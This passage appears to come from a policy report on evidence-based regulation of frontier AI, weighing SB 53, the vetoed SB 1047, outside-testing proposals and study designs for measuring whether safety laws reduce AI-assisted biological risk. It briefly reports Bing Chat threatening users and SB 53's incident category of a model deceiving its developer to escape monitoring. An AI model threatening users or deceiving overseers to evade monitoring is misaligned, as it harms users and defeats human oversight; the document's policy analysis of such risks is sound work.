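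Newsom's point about smaller models concerns the harm link, since people who misuse AI might switch to those models. That possibility is a good reason to study switching, but it doesn't show that the bill would have failed.

Other critics want evidence about the risk itself. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. A randomised trial can measure part of the marginal risk for biological weapons. But the trial requires a model without its safeguards, and only the developer can supply one for the leading closed models. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. Nobody has such data for AI-assisted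 epidemics either, but a lack of data doesn't indicate whether a risk is negligible or large.

The best argument for waiting is that bad rules can be hard to remove. SB 53, the California law that followed the veto, uses a computing threshold to define the models it covers. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update such definitions, but the final law only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If the threshold proves to be a poor guide to danger, legislators will have to pass another law to change it. A rule can also cause problems its supporters did not intend. Developers have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and the UK or never released them there, as Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues at GovAI note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), although regulation is only one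 possible reason.

### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting the proof. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and others give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those missions were weak evidence of safety, because the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate after nine successes in a row is about 28 per cent.

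Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because many of these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 has since covered six or more of these goals, at least partly, for large developers.

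Casper and colleagues describe the downside of one such rule, registering large models, as practically negligible. That is reasonable for registration, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take skilled staff away from other safety work. They reply that leading developers have already committed to the most burdensome measures. Those commitments lower both the estimated burden of a rule requiring the same measures and its estimated benefit.

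They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". But the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and male smokers were dying of it at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Opponents of tobacco rules were disputing the cause of deaths that had already happened, whereas nobody has yet died in an AI-assisted epidemic.

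Climate change is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted damage before they could detect it. But they could measure rising carbon dioxide and had tested the physics of how it traps heat. The evidence that AI helps novices make a virus is much weaker, since the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit.

Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved right, but other warnings have not. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. The diet-food industry, which had an obvious interest in delay, called for more research, and Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. The industry turned out to be right. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

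The tobacco comparison is therefore a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but not a reason to assume that they are wrong. Casper and colleagues apply this check to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of the 17 had ties to companies that the article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't affect whether the argument is sound.

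The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a high standard of proof for "highly committal" policies, but they too called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts historical analysis and simulations as evidence alongside empirical research, and recommends that governments "trust but verify" what companies tell them. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts cheap rules that produce information and wants good evidence before an expensive, permanent ban. They disagree mainly about measures in between, such as the outside-testing law, a process rule that could delay every new frontier model by six weeks.

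### How much proof a measure needs

Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench an ineffective policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule costs c a year, prevents harm worth b a year if it works, and has a probability p of working. If nobody will ever learn more, a government should adopt it when

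p × b > c, or p > c ÷ b

A rule can be justified at a lower probability of success if the harm it addresses is more severe, but it needs a higher probability if it imposes a greater burden.

The value of waiting depends on what a government would learn. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and has a 20 per cent chance of working, in which case it prevents $40 million of harm a year. It fails the simple test because its expected benefit is only $8 million a year, less than its cost. Suppose also that a two-year study would show whether the rule works, and that the government is planning for ten years. If the study can be done without adopting the rule, waiting for the result is worth 0.2 × 8 × $30 million = $48 million on average. Adopting the rule at once and repealing it if it fails is worth $44 million on average, because the expected loss over the first two years is $4 million.

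If the study needs data that only the rule can produce, waiting is worth nothing and adopting the rule is still worth $44 million. This is Casper and colleagues' argument in numbers. But it assumes that legislators repeal a rule that fails. If there is a probability e that they keep it anyway, the value is

44 − 64e

in millions of dollars, which is negative if e is above about 69 per cent. This is the critics' argument about entrenchment. A legislature can influence both answers through the way it writes the rule, by making the rule produce evidence and by giving it an end date.

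The table applies this reasoning to several measures, using the five levels of proof from the previous section. The last column is based on judgement rather than a formula.

| Measure | Cost, and how easy it is to undo | Harm it targets | What waiting would teach | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports of near misses | Low, easy to undo | Severe and irreversible | Almost nothing, because the reports are the evidence | Level 1 |
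| Six weeks of outside testing | Moderate, fairly easy to undo | Severe and irreversible | Something about switching, little about fixing | Level 1, with a built-in evaluation and an end date |
| Emergency shutdown of one model | High but brief | Severe, irreversible and perhaps imminent | Nothing in time | Specific evidence that this model is dangerous |
| Labels on AI-made election images | Low, easy to undo | Frequent and partly reversible | A lot, because states already have different rules | Level 3 before more states adopt them |
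| Permanent ban on downloadable weights | High, hard to undo | Severe and irreversible | A lot, from trials with and without safeguards | Level 4, and a tested range for switching |

The last row is the most debatable, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Waiting for level 4 could therefore lead to permanent damage. A government could partly avoid this problem by delaying the release of one worrying model's weights while a trial runs, which is much less restrictive than permanently banning all weight releases.

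An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, favours a compromise called if-then commitments. Companies or governments agree in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place. Until a test finds the capability, developers only have to prepare a plan and keep testing. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Agreeing in advance also avoids starting a legislative process, which may take two years, only after the danger has appeared.

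If-then commitments handle uncertainty about the danger better than uncertainty about the safeguards. A model can cross the threshold and trigger a safeguard that nobody has shown to work. The threshold may also be a poor indicator of danger, as the written virology test may have been. The safeguards therefore need testing as much as the capabilities that trigger them.

### Writing the evaluation into the law

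A legislature can write a law that produces evidence about its own effects. The outside-testing law should first establish a baseline by requiring developers to hand over a year of records from before the law, showing which models outsiders tested, which flaws each developer knew about and how quickly it fixed them. Developers will find it harder to alter these records if collection starts when the law passes rather than when testing becomes compulsory.

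The law should also name in advance the outcomes to be measured and who will measure them. Suitable outcomes would be the share of serious flaws fixed within 90 days and the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task. Without named outcomes, supporters can later point to whichever measure improved, such as the number of tests performed.

The regulator can use lotteries to create the comparison. A lottery can decide which test results a second team will check, which less dangerous flaws get formal follow-up, and the order in which smaller developers take on new duties. The law has to authorise this explicitly, because a company might otherwise complain that the regulator is treating it worse than its competitors.

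Researchers will need data that developers don't want to publish. Since 1976, American aviation staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. An AI law could similarly bar evaluators from sharing what they see for use in lawsuits. This conflicts with Casper and colleagues' aim of letting courts compare developers' safety documents so that careless companies lose cases. But they also quote legal advice warning engineers not to put dangers in writing. A sensible rule would keep the documents that developers must produce anyway open to courts, and protect only the data that evaluators collect for research.

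The money should come from a levy on developers, paid to an independent office that chooses the researchers. If ten developers split a yearly budget of $20 million equally, one with revenue of $500 million would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The office should have to publish every study it funds, including those that find no effect.

Finally, the law needs a review date with a stated consequence. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a good precedent. Governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer before scientists had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica. The treaty required them to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. In 1990 they replaced the cuts with a complete phase-out.

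Automatic expiry is a stronger protection against entrenchment, but if a law lapses whenever its evaluation is inconclusive, a developer that dislikes the law can delay access until the time runs out. The legislature could let the six-week testing duty expire after four years unless it votes to renew it, while keeping the duty to supply data in force. It could also extend the deadline by the length of any delay that a developer causes.

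### What evidence SB 53 produces

Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma because it makes companies disclose information that can guide later policies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows how much of the causal chain this information covers.

| What the law requires | Who sees it | Link it informs |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, with reasons for material changes | The public | Fixing, but only what the developer promises |
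| A report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public, with redactions | Finding |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Finding |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office, which issues anonymised totals from 2027 | Harm, mostly after it has happened |
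| Protected disclosures by staff | Managers or authorities, with anonymised totals from 2027 | Finding and fixing |

Nothing in the table measures the hindering link, because the law doesn't require anyone to test how much a safeguard limits what a misuser can do. A developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards, but it may use them very little.

The incident reports will leave out most near misses. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If a novice tried to grow a virus with a model's help and failed, the developer would not have to report it.

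The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a limited counterfactual, since it leaves out information that people can get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore discount help that is also in a textbook, but not help that is otherwise available only from a competitor's model. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the developer's risk assessment can't show how much help a misuser would lose if this one model refused.

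SB 53 also doesn't provide for a study of its own effects. Each year, the Department of Technology must consider recent evidence and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to ask whether the law has changed how developers behave or reduced any harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, but the final law doesn't require them.

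People disagree about how much verification remains. Singer and colleagues write that the approach gives government bodies the power to check what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's description fits the law's text better. The attorney general can sue, and the emergency office reviews incident reports, but nobody has a duty to inspect developers routinely.

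One clause requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. A later law could give researchers confidential access to those records, which would supply part of the missing baseline. For documents published in January 2026, the law would have to take effect by early 2031, after which developers may delete the records.

The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building more capable AI. Better evaluations would improve the evidence on finding and possibly on hindering, and fuller incident reports would improve the evidence on harm.

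### Whether newer proposals would measure their own effects

California may soon consider something close to the outside-testing law. In September 2026, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited several apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products. Two months later, the governor's office published recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

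The governor who vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence therefore now supports some of its main ideas. The new incidents are a good reason to take the danger more seriously, but they aren't evidence that independent testing reduces it. None of the headline recommendations is a plan to find out whether testing does, and California's existing audit laws won't show this by themselves. Moses explains that one creates a voluntary scheme for certified verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

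According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would leave several months to collect a baseline. An urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, would remove most of that time and make the records developers already hold even more important.

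The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These requirements would produce evidence about developers' conduct. The sponsors' summary of the July version does not mention a study of the bill's own effects, though the summary may have left one out. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version in November. The Evidence Act of 2019 already requires large federal agencies to plan evaluations and appoint an evaluation officer. A federal AI regulator could use that duty to study its own rules, but the duty doesn't guarantee access to developers' data or a baseline for comparison.

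Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to report on the evaluation of the Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The reports must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. When the Commission proposes amendments, it must also consider how AI systems affect health, safety and fundamental rights. But the article doesn't require baseline data or an estimate of what would have happened without the Act, so the Commission could comply with a thorough process evaluation.

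### A research programme for the outside-testing law

Research is most useful when a result could change the decision, so evaluators should work out beforehand which results would. Averaging the low, middle and high values for each link in the previous section gives 0.67 for finding, 0.48 for fixing, 0.37 for hindering and 0.52 for harm. Their product is about 0.061, so on average the law removes 6.1 per cent of the epidemic risk from the covered models. If those models account for half of the risk that AI adds, the law removes about 3 per cent of the added risk.

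Righetti's central estimates imply that capable AI without new safeguards adds about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the law would save

0.0085 × 0.03 × 100,000 ≈ 26 lives a year

on average. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, which makes the benefit about $335 million a year. If the law costs $100 million a year, it is worth having even though most of the evidence is weak. But a six-week delay to every frontier model might cost developers and users more than $335 million, in which case the law would fail this test. An epidemic that killed a million people would raise the benefit tenfold.

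The last column of the next table shows how low each value would have to be for a law costing $100 million to stop being worthwhile, if the other values stayed at their averages.

| Study, in order | Who must grant access | Rough duration | Result that would count against the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconstruct what developers would have found and fixed anyway | Developers, for old release plans and lists of known flaws | 3 to 6 months | Finding value below 0.20 |
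| 2. Test switching on a computer-based task | One developer, for a model with and without its fixes | 6 months | Harm value below 0.15 |
| 3. Register flaws, repeat the tests and randomise follow-up | Developers and outside testers, through a state office | 12 to 18 months | Fixing value below 0.14 |
| 4. Run a laboratory trial with and without the fixes | A developer, for frozen versions, and a laboratory | About a year, with preparation | Hindering value below 0.11 |
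| 5. Update the risk model | Developers and security agencies, for records of attempted misuse | 3 months, repeated after major releases | AI adds less than 0.25 percentage points of yearly risk |

Studies 1 and 2 come first because they are fairly quick and can begin before any law passes, if a developer cooperates. The switching study also concerns the most uncertain link. If it shows that nearly everyone who loses help from one model succeeds with another, there is little point in paying for the laboratory trial, and the legislature should try to cover more models or spend the money on something harder to avoid, such as DNA screening. A value close to 0.15 should not settle the matter, because a computer-based task is only a rough substitute for laboratory work.

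Study 3 depends on the law more than the other studies do, since developers have little reason to volunteer to have a state office retest flaws in their models. The office should also record how long testing delays each release, because the law's burden is as uncertain as its benefit. If most of the delay comes from waiting for access, testers could start on earlier versions while the developer is still working on the model, then check the final version in a week or two.

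The thresholds are no more reliable than the invented cost and rough risk estimate used to set them. Several moderately bad results could also together undermine the case for the law, even if none crosses its own threshold. The office should therefore recalculate the total benefit after each study, using a method it publishes before the first result arrives.

Time may be the hardest constraint. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as next summer. If those people are right, studies 3 and 4 would finish after the most important decisions had been made. A legislature that takes this possibility seriously has reason to pass the testing duty with an end date and run the studies while it is in force. A legislature that expects slower progress could wait about six months for the first two studies.
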